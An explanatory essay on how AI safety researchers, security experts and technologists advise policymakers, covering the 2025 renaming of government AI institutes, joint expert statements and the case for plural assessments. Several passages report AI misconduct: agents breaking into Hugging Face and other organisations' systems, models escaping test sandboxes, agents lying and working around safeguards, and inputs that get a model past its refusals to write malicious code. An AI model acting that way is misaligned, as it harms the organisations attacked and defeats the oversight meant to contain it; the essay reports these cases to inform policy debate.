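# Joint advice to policymakers from AI safety researchers, security experts and technologists

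## The three expert groups and why officials want them to agree

Governments take advice on rules for artificial intelligence from several kinds of specialist. AI safety researchers study how AI systems could cause harm by failing, by behaving in ways their makers did not intend, or by escaping human control. Security experts defend computer systems, now including AI systems, against attackers. Technologists, the engineers and computer scientists who build and deploy AI, know what the systems can do and what it would cost to comply with a rule. Officials often ask all three groups the same question and get different answers, partly because the groups disagree and partly because they use the same words to mean different things. People in and around these groups have proposed ways to coordinate the advice, such as joint statements and common procedures for reporting flaws.

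### What each group studies and counts as evidence

AI safety became prominent in the mid-2000s because of worry about machines more capable than people. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, trace how the field widened to cover accidents in ordinary machine learning and then, for some writers, nearly every harm AI can do. Safety researchers work in AI companies, universities, non-profit institutes and government testing bodies. Their evidence includes experiments in which a model misbehaves, measurements of dangerous abilities, and theoretical arguments about systems that nobody has built yet. They rely heavily on theory because the outcome that worries many of them most, people losing control of a very capable system, might leave nobody able to collect data afterwards. They often use "risk" to mean an extremely severe harm whose probability is low or unknown.

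Security experts work in companies' security teams, in specialist firms and in agencies such as Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. They think in terms of assets, adversaries who want them and vulnerabilities those adversaries can use. Their best evidence is an attack that works, and a long period without incidents does little to outweigh it, because attackers choose when to strike. When they say "risk", they usually mean a threat, which Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, defines as an event that could affect a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. Most of them work for employers whose daily worries are ransomware, leaked data and failed audits, so loss of control over some future AI is rarely part of the job.

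Technologists work in companies, universities and open-source projects, and they trust benchmark scores, pre-release tests and how a product behaves with real users. They tend to see risk as the chance that the product will not do what it should. Khlaaf objects strongly, arguing that AI's builders have excused themselves from safety by treating a system as safe if it does what its makers intended. Her example is a self-driving car whose specification requires it to take the correct lane before a turn. A car could do this every time and still endanger those behind it, so a separate safety requirement forbids it to cross a lane boundary if doing so would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared.

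Engineers use a standard definition of risk. ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international standard, defines it as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. Khlaaf applies this definition to a language model whose biased output harms some groups more than others, rating the severity "critical" and putting the likelihood between one in a thousand and one in ten. When a safety researcher applies it to loss of control, the whole argument is about the likelihood. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop, identifies five research traditions behind current attempts to model AI risk, including safety engineering, the study of catastrophic AI risk and the quantification of cybersecurity risk. If an official asks how big a risk is, one expert could sincerely answer with a failure rate, another with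 a working attack and a third with a scenario.

The groups overlap. Khlaaf writes as a safety engineer, published her 2023 paper with the security firm Trail of Bits, and later became chief AI scientist at AI Now, a policy research institute. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 experts, divided them differently, into safety researchers, academics and people in industry.

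### Safety, security and the cases that are both

AI safety means preventing harm from AI systems that fail, behave in ways their makers did not intend, or escape human control. AI security means protecting AI systems from deliberate attack or theft, and protecting others from people who use AI to attack. If gaps in a chatbot's training data lead it to give wrong medical advice to a user who relies on it, that is a safety failure. Stealing a company's model or slipping corrupted examples into its training data is a security problem.

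Lin and colleagues use an example from network engineering to explain why methods from one field can fail in the other. Alice sends Bob a message *m* over a noisy line. To catch accidental errors, she attaches a checksum, a short number S = CRC(*m*) that anyone can compute from the message. Bob recomputes it from what he received, and if the two don't match, he knows there was an error. But the checksum doesn't protect against deliberate changes. If Eve alters the message, she can attach a new checksum computed from her version, and Bob won't notice. To detect this, Alice needs a code that also depends on a secret key *k* that only she and Bob have, S = MAC(*m*, *k*).

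An attack that disables a model's safeguards concerns both AI safety and security. Developers train a model to refuse requests for malicious code, for example, and add filters to catch such output. The attacker composes an input that gets past both, and the model writes the code. Lin and colleagues class the attack as a security breach, because somebody intended it, and treat the resulting harm as a safety failure. The remedy matters more to an official than the label, and the two fields favour different remedies. A safety team will want to retrain the model so that the behaviour is harder to bring out, while a security team will assume that some attacks always get through and will want to limit who has access and monitor what they do. The remedies can also conflict. Lin and colleagues point out that openness about how a model works helps both the people who debug it and the people who attack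 it.

Experts have not settled whether criminals who use a working model against third parties are a safety problem or a security problem. Khlaaf defines safety as protecting the surroundings from the system and security as protecting the system from its surroundings, so a fraudster with a chatbot would count as a safety problem. Lin and colleagues sort cases by intent, which makes the fraudster look like a security problem. The International AI Safety Report of 2025, an evidence review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, put malicious use under safety, but within weeks of its publication the British government was putting malicious use under security.

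### How governments changed their wording in 2025

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, wanted it to explore everything from bias and misinformation to "the most extreme risks of all", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. But at an international summit in Paris in February 2025, the US vice president, JD Vance, said he was there to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, according to the Washington Examiner's *JD Vance praises AI as ‘most promising’ technology seen ‘in generations’*. Britain and the United States both declined to sign the summit's declaration.

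That Friday, 14 February, Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the body the AI Security Institute. The UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, listed the institute's concerns as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It also announced a criminal misuse team and said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". In it, Kyle promised that the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, told Parliament that the name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on". This is hard to reconcile with Sunak's brief, at least on bias. Loss of control remained a concern after the renaming. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) cited Bengio's report for the possibility that risks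 would come "from the models themselves" as well as from criminals.

The American change came later and took a different form. On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The new name omits "security", but the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) directs the center towards "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The word "demonstrable" favours the kind of evidence that security experts can produce on request, and puts anyone with a theoretical argument about future systems at a disadvantage. A draft bill from the House Science Committee (2026) would rename the center the "Center for AI Security and Innovation".

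Experts disagreed about the changes. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told The Independent that a range of harms to people and society might now go unaddressed, and Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact said the move downgraded ethics. Khlaaf, in *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, welcomed signs that the institute might examine the military use of AI, but warned against superficial scrutiny "under the banner of security" that would clear systems before they were ready. Bhatti, by contrast, complained in *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* that the institute still concentrated on narrow risks when it could have promoted the use of AI. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*, saw the American change as a turn from long-term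 risk and public accountability to speed and competition, while MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, included a statement that the core mission would continue under a new name.

Most of the praise for the gains, such as a clearer focus and closer ties with the intelligence agencies, came from the government and the institute's own chair, Ian Hogarth. There is also an independent argument for the new word. Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* found that experts agree on what AI security covers but not on what AI safety covers, though the experts it quoted work for security companies, which may have influenced the finding. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) goes further, arguing that much of what laws and company frameworks call safety was already security, because it checks whether a model stays inside limits that its developer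 wrote. Society decides which risks are tolerable, and a model can respect all its developer's limits without anybody having asked society.

### Why officials want consistent answers

There is little direct evidence that officials want experts to agree. Surveys of legislators and their staff have mostly covered other topics. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) reports that 57% of congressional aides want a mixture of federal and state rules for AI. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) describes a poll in which 40 state legislators answered six questions about their own use of AI and about policy. The most relevant survey comes from another field. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 115 former officials of the US Environmental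 Protection Agency, who said they valued outside comments that contained data and technical recommendations. This leaves open whether they also wanted the commenters to agree. The case that officials want consistency therefore rests mainly on the conditions they work under and on some revealing remarks.

Time is the most obvious of these conditions. The Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting, which produces forecasts for decision-makers, held a competition for policy briefs on AI because its organiser thought most advice from the safety field read like a literature review. The centre supplied forecasts for five scenarios and a four-page template modelled on what political leaders receive. Entrants submitted 29 briefs that set out options and recommended one. The organiser pictured a reader with 15 minutes for the brief and 48 hours to make a recommendation. Those figures are his estimates,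 which nobody has measured, but if they are even roughly right, an official has no time to work out why two specialists disagree.

More time might not help much, because most officials have no independent way to judge between specialists. *Supplying State Legislatures With Scientific Expertise* reports that about 4% of American state legislators have training in science, health care or engineering. Many officials now turn to AI itself, perhaps partly because a chatbot gives one answer. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) describes a survey of 2,060 US federal policymakers and senior staff in which 27% said that AI informs their view of a topic, up from 17% a year earlier. That put AI level with experts and web searches.

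People who cannot judge an argument often judge the motives of whoever is making it. In September 2026, after industry leaders had issued stark warnings about AI, Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) asked Republican senators for their reactions. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, saw the warnings as "rent-seeking by giant companies" that wanted protection from competitors. Ted Budd wondered whether the companies were "generating their own demand for future security products". The journalist Josh Marshall, who calls himself a neophyte on the subject, also started with motives. In Talking Points Memo's *Trying to Make Sense of the AI Experts*, he considered what the AI companies would gain from a slowdown before he tried to work out what their systems had done. The senators' reactions suggest that officials want more than agreement. The heads of AI companies had just appeared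 to agree, and Cruz took their appeal for regulation as a reason for suspicion. Agreement among people with the same financial interest is weak evidence, and the senators treated it that way.

Officials must also defend what they decide. American agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule, then invite and consider public comments before making it final. Tran and colleagues describe a study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. According to the study, agencies acknowledge comments to build a record they can defend in court. Presidents of both parties have also promised that science will guide the rules. In 2021 a memorandum from Joe Biden's administration committed agencies to "the best available science and data". Donald Trump's administration withdrew it and ordered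 agencies to rely on science that is reproducible and transparent. Kyle made a similar promise in his letter, writing of a "scientific basis of evidence" that would help policymakers keep the country safe. Officials who have made such promises are in an awkward position when scientists disagree in public.

Opponents can nearly always find an expert of their own. Tran and colleagues cite research which found that only 5% of the scientific papers cited by congressional committees and think tanks were cited by both the Republican and the Democratic side. They note that no single body can form an expert consensus on AI. Their own study of 2,664 substantive comments on 40 proposed AI rules and requests for information found that the research commenters cited was split almost evenly between peer-reviewed articles and preprints, so officials cannot rely on publication status to narrow down the research.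 Senators can also choose speakers for hearings and briefings to suit the message they want. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, named Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra as the speakers for a session on 16 September. All three have warned publicly about losing control of AI. Companies and campaigners were also divided. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, reported that OpenAI supported talks in Cruz's committee that Anthropic and AI safety groups feared would let the industry police itself.

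Waiting for the experts to agree is also risky. By the time the evidence about a fast-moving technology is clear, it may be too late to act on it, a problem that people in AI policy call the evidence dilemma. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that too high a standard of proof leads governments to neglect some risks systematically, and that the tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They want governments to start with rules that bring evidence to light. Officials who will act only on unanimous advice face a similar problem, because one unconvinced expert, or anyone who can afford to hire that expert, can block action.

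### Three meanings of "a unified answer"

When officials ask experts for a unified answer, they may be asking for a shared vocabulary, a shared account of the facts or a shared recommendation. These are very different requests. In July 2026, for example, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Experts with a shared vocabulary would all mean the same thing if they called this a safety failure or a security breach. Experts with a shared account of the facts would agree on what the agents did, why, and how likely it is to happen again. Experts with a shared recommendation would agree on what the government should do about it.

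People can agree on how an incident happened and still disagree about what policy should follow. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) describes a hearing at which witnesses explained in detail how the agents had broken in. Josh Hawley, the Republican chairing the hearing, concluded that developers should pay for the damage their systems cause, saying "if you break it, you pay for it." Senators still split over whether slowing AI down would hand the lead to China, a question that details of the break-in could not settle.

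Officials under different pressures also need different things from experts. An official with 15 minutes needs a recommendation, while one who has to defend a rule in court needs an account of the facts that will survive a challenge, even if some experts would have chosen another rule. A common vocabulary, which Khlaaf was asking for in 2023, is probably the easiest thing for experts to agree on, but by itself it only makes their disagreements easier to see.

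Proposals for coordination differ in what the experts would share. Supporters of a joint position want members of several expert groups to sign a single recommendation. Others prefer one shared assessment of the evidence that records disagreement and leaves the choice of policy to governments, which is roughly the task of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. Advocates of what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein named "incompletely theorized agreement" want the groups to agree on measures while keeping their separate reasons. A more practical proposal is to standardise procedures for testing models and reporting flaws, without trying to align opinions. Others think experts serve officials best when they judge separately and don't reconcile their differences.

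## The case for a single joint position

The main theoretical support for a joint position, a single recommendation signed by members of all three groups, comes from political science and predates the AI debate. In *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on expertise and international policy, Peter Haas (1992) argued that when governments don't understand a problem, they work out what they want by borrowing an explanation from a network of specialists, which he called an epistemic community. He also argued that whoever supplies the explanation shapes the policy.

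### Why united experts gain influence

Haas set four conditions for calling a network an epistemic community. Its members must share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes a problem and which policies would reduce it, standards for deciding whether a claim is valid, and a practical policy goal. They can come from different disciplines. Keynesians might qualify, but economists as a whole don't, because they share methods but not values.

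Such a network gains influence when officials are uncertain, especially after a crisis. In ordinary times, leaders follow their political interests and agencies follow their routines. Haas argued that after a shock, leaders may not know who their allies are or how to stay in power, and agencies' routines may stop working. Specialists can then explain what caused the problem and what each option would probably lead to, and sometimes they can tell a government what its interests are. For this influence to last, the network's members must also win posts in ministries, regulators and international bodies.

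The argument for a joint position is that divided expert advice gives politics more influence over decisions. Haas observed that when the evidence is ambiguous and experts have split into factions, issues tend to be resolved "less on their technical merits than on their political ones". If AI safety researchers, security experts and technologists each give an official a different answer, the official can pick the most convenient one.

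Two of the historical cases, ozone protection and nuclear arms control, resemble AI. When research showed that certain industrial chemicals threatened the ozone layer, atmospheric scientists employed by industry stuck to their beliefs even though these hurt their company. That is encouraging, since many AI safety researchers and technologists work for the companies they would have to restrain. In the nuclear case, *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) found that a community of American experts did much to create the international understanding on which arms control rested. No leader had any experience of nuclear war, so leaders relied on the experts' theories and models, much as officials would have to do with loss of control over AI.

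The theory explains how united experts can sway a government, but nobody knows how often they do. Scholars picked these cases partly because experts seemed to matter in them. Haas acknowledged that studies of science advice in American policy had mostly found its influence slight and short-lived. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complained that most research on epistemic communities still focused narrowly on groups of scientists and on single cases.

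The three AI groups don't meet all of Haas's conditions either. They have different standards of validity, because each trusts its own kind of evidence. Together they look more like the temporary alliances Haas also described. For example, several groups of natural scientists worked with a community of ecologists to clean up the Mediterranean, although they shared only some of the ecologists' beliefs and values. An alliance like that can agree on a text about one issue without becoming a single community.

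Haas added a test for telling experts from lobbyists. If new evidence undermined their beliefs about causes, members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate, while an interest group would carry on. A signature can stay on an open letter after the signatory's views change, so an official who relies on the letter should check whether the signatories still believe what they signed. Even a current consensus among experts may be mistaken, as Haas acknowledged.

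### Whether experts can agree in time

A joint position is of little use if it arrives after the decision. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI models can do, discusses this problem in *Science and speculation* (2026) and compares science to a court of law. Courts exclude rumours even when they would be informative, and science similarly excludes arguments that a careful individual might find convincing. This makes science slow. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet, about 80 years before scientists reached anything like a consensus and 94 years before the first report of the UN's climate panel.

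Cotra thinks the slowness is usually worth it, because people who started from very different assumptions can all accept the result. Although she worries about human extinction, she had some sympathy for writers who argued that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. She expects that if governments loosened their scientific standards, they would be more likely to ban vaccines than to write good rules for AI.

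But she also thinks there is "a serious chance" that applying these standards to AI will get people killed, because the technology changes faster than anyone can study it. A randomised trial by METR found that early-2025 AI tools slowed software developers down a little. When her colleagues moved on to tools from late 2025, the experiment broke down because developers were so reluctant to be assigned to work without AI that they dropped out or changed which tasks they worked on.

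Cotra is hopeful because many old questions now have answers and evidence is plentiful. Ten or fifteen years ago, people argued about whether anyone would build AI agents, connect them to the internet or let them run unsupervised. Developers have since done all of these things, and there are thousands of public examples of agents lying, cheating and working around safeguards. Cotra defines a scientific consensus as just a set of facts that the relevant scientists agree on. She believes there is "a shot" at one strong enough to support serious technical standards before it is too late, and that rapid progress in AI could move the consensus forward too.

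The essay doesn't estimate the chance of success, although the first reader to comment on this point asked for an estimate. Its argument supports some joint positions much better than others. Experts can agree that a model must pass certain tests before release without agreeing on how likely extinction is, but they would have to agree on much more to support a ban on a whole class of systems. Getting evidence faster also doesn't guarantee that experts will agree faster. By September 2026, several companies had disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, and everyone had roughly the same facts. Yet Johnson (2026) reported in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* that security experts were disputing "AI doomer" accounts and arguing that established security controls could manage the threat.

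### How experts write a joint statement

The quickest way to state a joint position is for one organisation to publish a short text and collect signatures. In March 2023 campaigners circulated a letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic didn't sign it. Two months later all three signed a single sentence published by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, that called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The sentence left out what governments should do, so people who opposed a pause could sign it. The centre said it wanted to open up discussion and show how many experts took the most severe risks seriously.

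In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, again published a statement that made a demand. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and political figures from left and right, and the total later passed 71,000. The range of signatories is good evidence that the idea has supporters outside the field, but so many are laypeople that the total shows little about expert opinion.

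People who refuse to sign a joint statement are harder to study than people who sign. A few explain themselves in public, as Yann LeCun did in 2023 when he disagreed with the one-sentence statement that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award with him, had just signed. Most give no public explanation. Organisers rarely publish how many people they asked, so an official can't tell whether several hundred signatures represent most of a field or a small part of it.

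A slower method is to write the text at a meeting. Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first of the *International Dialogues on AI Safety* near Oxford in October 2023 to bring Chinese and Western scientists together. Further meetings followed in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai, with support from the Safe AI Forum, which takes no money from corporate AI labs. On the first day in Beijing, in March 2024, the participants discussed research agendas and possible regulation, then drew up a list of red lines that AI developers should never cross. They presented it to senior Chinese officials and chief executives the next day. In Venice that September, they again wrote a statement and took it directly to policymakers, including Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland.

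This arrangement fits Haas's theory well, because some signatories also hold posts from which they can act. Kwok-Yan Lam, who signed in Beijing and Venice, runs Singapore's AI Safety Institute, which has since published *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Sebastian Hallensleben, who signed in Venice, chairs the European committee that writes technical standards for AI. Lam, Dawn Song and Ed Felten all have backgrounds in computer security, but far more of the signatories are AI scientists and governance scholars.

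It is hard to say what the dialogues have achieved. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) argued that scientists can keep talking when governments fall out, partly because they are comfortable admitting uncertainty, but warned that policymakers can "co-opt, re-frame or even blame" them. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reported that Hinton discussed AI safety privately with Chinese officials around the time of the Shanghai meeting in July 2025. In September 2026, more than 27 heads of state and government called for AI to remain under human control, according to AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026). The scientists and many other campaigners had wanted something like this, and nobody can separate their contributions.

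People inside the AI companies have also written their own texts, including *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, all employees of companies building frontier models, and the number later reached 1,386. The signatories asked for the ability to slow down but left open whether anyone should use it. In the published comments, Leo Gao of OpenAI wanted to slow the race, while Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, warned that a bad implementation could make things worse. Song, by then a vice-president at Meta, pointed to tests in which AI agents found and exploited real software flaws.

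A month later, more than 100 organisations signed OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. They included AI developers and security firms such as CrowdStrike and Trail of Bits, and CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (2026) reported their warning that there was little time to prepare. The call brings together two of the three groups, but they signed as companies, and many of them sell the protection they recommend. Senator Budd's suspicion that AI companies were creating demand for their own security products applies more to this call than to any statement signed by individual scientists.

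### How cryptographers gave governments one answer

Security experts have their own model of a joint position, older than any of the AI statements. In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper Chip, a device that would encrypt phone calls but let the authorities recover the keys. The government eventually abandoned it, but officials remained interested in similar ideas, and in 1997 a group of cryptographers and security researchers published a report on the risks of such schemes. By 2015 law enforcement agencies were again asking for guaranteed access to encrypted data, and many of the same researchers responded together.

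*Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) had 15 authors, including Whitfield Diffie, a co-inventor of public-key cryptography, and Ronald Rivest, who helped to invent the RSA cipher. They concluded that nobody knew how to guarantee police access to encrypted messages without making everyone less secure. Modern systems often use a fresh key for each conversation and then delete it, so that a thief who breaks in later can't read old messages. Guaranteed access would require somebody to store keys that could recover those messages. The stored keys would attract the most capable attackers, and anyone who stole them could read whatever the police could. Adding such access would also make already complicated systems harder to check for flaws.

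CircleID (2015) thought the paper's list of authors was as noteworthy as its content, because the list included three generations of senior security experts. An industry group that fights spam and malware gave the authors an award. In October 2015, three months after the paper first appeared, FBI director James Comey told a Senate committee that the Obama administration would not seek legislation for the time being.

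Technology companies and civil liberties groups had also lobbied hard for that decision, and the Clipper Chip had failed before the 1997 report existed, so it would be wrong to credit the decision to the paper. The dispute also continued afterward. In February 2016 the FBI obtained a court order telling Apple to help unlock a dead gunman's iPhone, and it dropped the case only when it found another way in. In 2018 Australia passed a law that lets its agencies compel companies to help them reach encrypted communications, although it forbids demands that would build a "systemic weakness" into a product.

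Agreement was also easier for these authors than it would be for the three AI groups. The authors belonged to one profession, shared the same standards of evidence and were answering a narrow technical question. They didn't have to agree on how much crime the police could solve with better access, or how much insecurity to accept in exchange.

### Whether a text everyone can sign says enough

Critics of joint statements object that a text everyone can sign is too vague to guide a decision. This is true of the 2023 sentence, since an official who fully accepted it would still not know whether to license AI developers, pay for research or ban something. The 2025 statement is more decisive because its signatories want a ban, but the conditions for lifting the ban are vague. Most scientists would have to agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and the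 plan would need "strong public buy-in". Nobody has specified which scientists count or how to measure their agreement. The organisers' own poll, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, found 64% in favour of the statement and 5% in favour of the status quo. A minister drafting a law would need to know whether 64% counts as strong buy-in.

The objection is weaker against *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), the nearest thing so far to a joint position between safety researchers and security experts. Its 420 signatories include Bengio and the cryptographer Dan Boneh. They published it in October in response to the incidents in which AI models escaped from sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them during tests, and broke into other organisations' systems. According to the letter,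 these incidents can be seen either as evidence that developers need to make models' behaviour more predictable or as careless lapses in security that stronger sandboxes would have prevented. The signatories concluded that both remedies are necessary.

The joint position avoids being an empty compromise by setting out what should come first. Scientists still have limited ability to predict what a model will do, so organisations should immediately contain models capable of cyber-attacks, starting by disconnecting them from the internet. An international body would then develop standards for giving such models more access, and organisations would have to report every containment failure to that body. The details would eventually become public. Officials could act on this, but someone would still have to define which models are "cyber-capable" and how strong "high-assurance" containment has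 to be.

The message also lost detail in the press. The news agency report, dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* (2026), called the signatories pioneers of AI, which left out the security researchers, and its headline referred to AI models in general. An official who read only the headline would have learned that scientists agreed, but would have thought their advice much more drastic than it was.

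Small groups can be even more specific. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, by Gardels, reproduces the recommendations from Venice. The scientists wanted an international body to ensure that states adopt a minimum set of measures, including a register of models. Developers would have to show that their systems won't cross red lines, and for the most capable models, states could require independent experts to approve the developer's safety argument before training continues. Funding for independent research on safety and verification would eventually reach a third of what the world spends on AI research and development. Gardels, a co-founder of the institute that hosted the meeting, credits "disinterested scientists" with the authority to make such demands. That description slightly overstates the group's independence, since a few of the signatories worked for AI developers, including Anthropic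 and the Chinese company Zhipu AI.

Specific texts seem to attract fewer signatures. AI Safety Connect's statement calls for liability rules, a regulator with enforcement powers, and auditors who choose their own tests and publish the results. Four days after its release, 22 organisations and nine individuals supported it. This fits the general pattern, although the comparison with 71,000 is unfair because the two campaigns differed in age, publicity and intended audience.

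Supporters of joint positions can reply that a broad statement shows that a worry is respectable, which makes it easier for a specialist or an official to raise it, and that a smaller group can then say what to do. They can also point out that vague wording is often not what prevents governments from acting. The Beijing red lines of March 2024 were fairly concrete and would prohibit AI systems that can copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, deceive their creators, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyber-attacks. Yet in September 2026 campaigners were still asking governments to open negotiations on international thresholds.

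This reply is convincing as long as the groups' recommendations can be combined. The October signatories could ask for both better-behaved models and better sandboxes because neither interferes with the other. They would have found it harder to agree on how much developers should reveal about their models' inner workings, where safety and security remedies can conflict. The letter contains no recommendation on that question.

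## The case for one assessment that records disagreement

Experts who disagree about what a government should do may still agree on what the evidence shows and where they read it differently. Some people think officials should ask only for one report, written by many experts, that sets out the state of the evidence and records their disagreements. They would leave the choice of policy to politicians, who have to answer for it. The argument comes mostly from disputes over climate change and energy. The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio leads, and a United Nations scientific panel, which he co-chairs, now apply a version of it to AI.

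### Why experts should leave the choice to officials

In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the American political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. described four roles for experts by imagining a visitor who asks where to eat. An issue advocate urges the visitor to go to one particular restaurant. A science arbiter answers the visitor's factual questions, and a pure scientist offers general information about nutrition. An honest broker goes through all the restaurants in town and lets the visitor choose. Pielke accepts open advocacy but objects to what he calls stealth issue advocacy, in which experts who want a particular policy present it as though the science required it.

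Pielke also offers a way to tell when facts are enough. If people in a building hear that a tornado may be coming, they all want to survive, so good information about its path settles what they should do. More information wouldn't settle an argument about abortion, because people disagree about values. Losing control of AI resembles the tornado in that almost nobody wants it. But a minister considering whether to slow AI down also has to weigh delayed medical research, the lead that China might gain and the chance that the danger isn't real. People who agree on every fact can weigh these differently. By Pielke's standard, a safety researcher who tells the minister that science demands a pause is making a political judgement without saying so.

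Andy Stirling, who studies science policy at the University of Sussex, objected to the pressure on advisers to reduce everything to one estimate of risk. In *Keep it complex* (2010), he told them to ask whether they know what could happen, and whether they know how likely each outcome is. Stirling calls the situation risk in the strict sense if they know both, uncertainty if they can list the outcomes but not the odds, ambiguity if they know the odds but disagree about which outcomes matter or how to compare them, and ignorance if they know neither. A security team that has run the same attack on a chatbot a thousand times is dealing with risk. Nobody who estimates the chance of losing control of some future system is in that position, so they have little data to put into the engineers' formula that combines probability with severity.

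Stirling drew his evidence from 63 peer-reviewed studies of the health and environmental costs of different ways of generating electricity. Each study gave a fairly narrow range, but the studies differed so much that an official could have justified almost any ranking of the technologies by picking the right studies. He wanted advice to be "plural and conditional", meaning that experts should give several reasonable answers and state the assumptions behind each. The Bank of England does something similar when it publishes how each committee member voted on interest rates.

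Plural advice is inconvenient for an official with 15 minutes to spare. It also seems to let politicians pick the answer that suits them, which was Haas's worry, though they can already do that by choosing their experts. Conditional advice at least shows what someone has to assume to reach that answer, and a minister who relies on a far-fetched assumption will find it harder to say that the scientists made the decision.

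### What a consensus can hide

John Beatty, a philosopher of science, and Alfred Moore, a political theorist, argued in *Should We Aim for Consensus?* (2010) that a panel need not lose authority when its members disagree, because a conclusion gets its authority from the quality of the deliberation behind it. A minority that the majority can't dismiss improves that deliberation. If outsiders discount anything short of unanimity, the majority will pressure dissenters, some dissenters will keep quiet, and the public will be misled about what the experts think.

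Beatty and Moore proposed "deliberative acceptance" instead. After a proper debate, members agree to let a conclusion stand as the group's position, even if some personally reject it, and the group reports accurately how far its members agree. Deciding which minority views deserve to be reported is hard, since the tobacco industry could always produce a dissenting scientist. Choosing panel members for their expertise partly solves this problem, because any dissenter on the panel has already passed some test of competence.

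A panel that reports only what its members can agree on can mislead its readers. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) projected that sea levels would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. The range left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica, because the models couldn't represent it and the scientists had no agreed figure. The IPCC said so in the text, but the top of the range was lower than the 88 centimetres in its previous report, and a reader who looked only at the numbers could have thought the danger had shrunk.

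Michael Oppenheimer and three colleagues (2007) criticised this in *The Limits of Consensus*. They accepted that consensus had helped to persuade governments that people were warming the climate. But they argued that governments now needed further agreement less than they needed a full account of the uncertainty, including extreme outcomes on which the experts differed. The IPCC later moved in this direction. In its 2021 report, it said it couldn't rule out a sea-level rise approaching two metres by 2100 if emissions were very high, although it had low confidence in the processes that might cause it.

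The same argument largely applies to AI. Experts disagree most about loss of control, which might also do the most damage, so a report limited to common ground would omit the risk officials most need to hear about. But a panel that includes every disaster any one member finds credible will make the world look more dangerous than most members believe it is, unless it also reports how many find each one credible.

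### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

The governments that met at Bletchley Park in 2023 commissioned the International AI Safety Report, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published its second edition in February. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate the members of its advisory panel, which comments on drafts but doesn't write them. The UK government's membership notice for the panel, updated in July 2025, lists 31 people, more than half of whom work for governments or intergovernmental bodies. The American nominee on that list was a deputy general counsel at the Department of Commerce, but the United States isn't among the 29 nominating countries listed in the 2026 edition.

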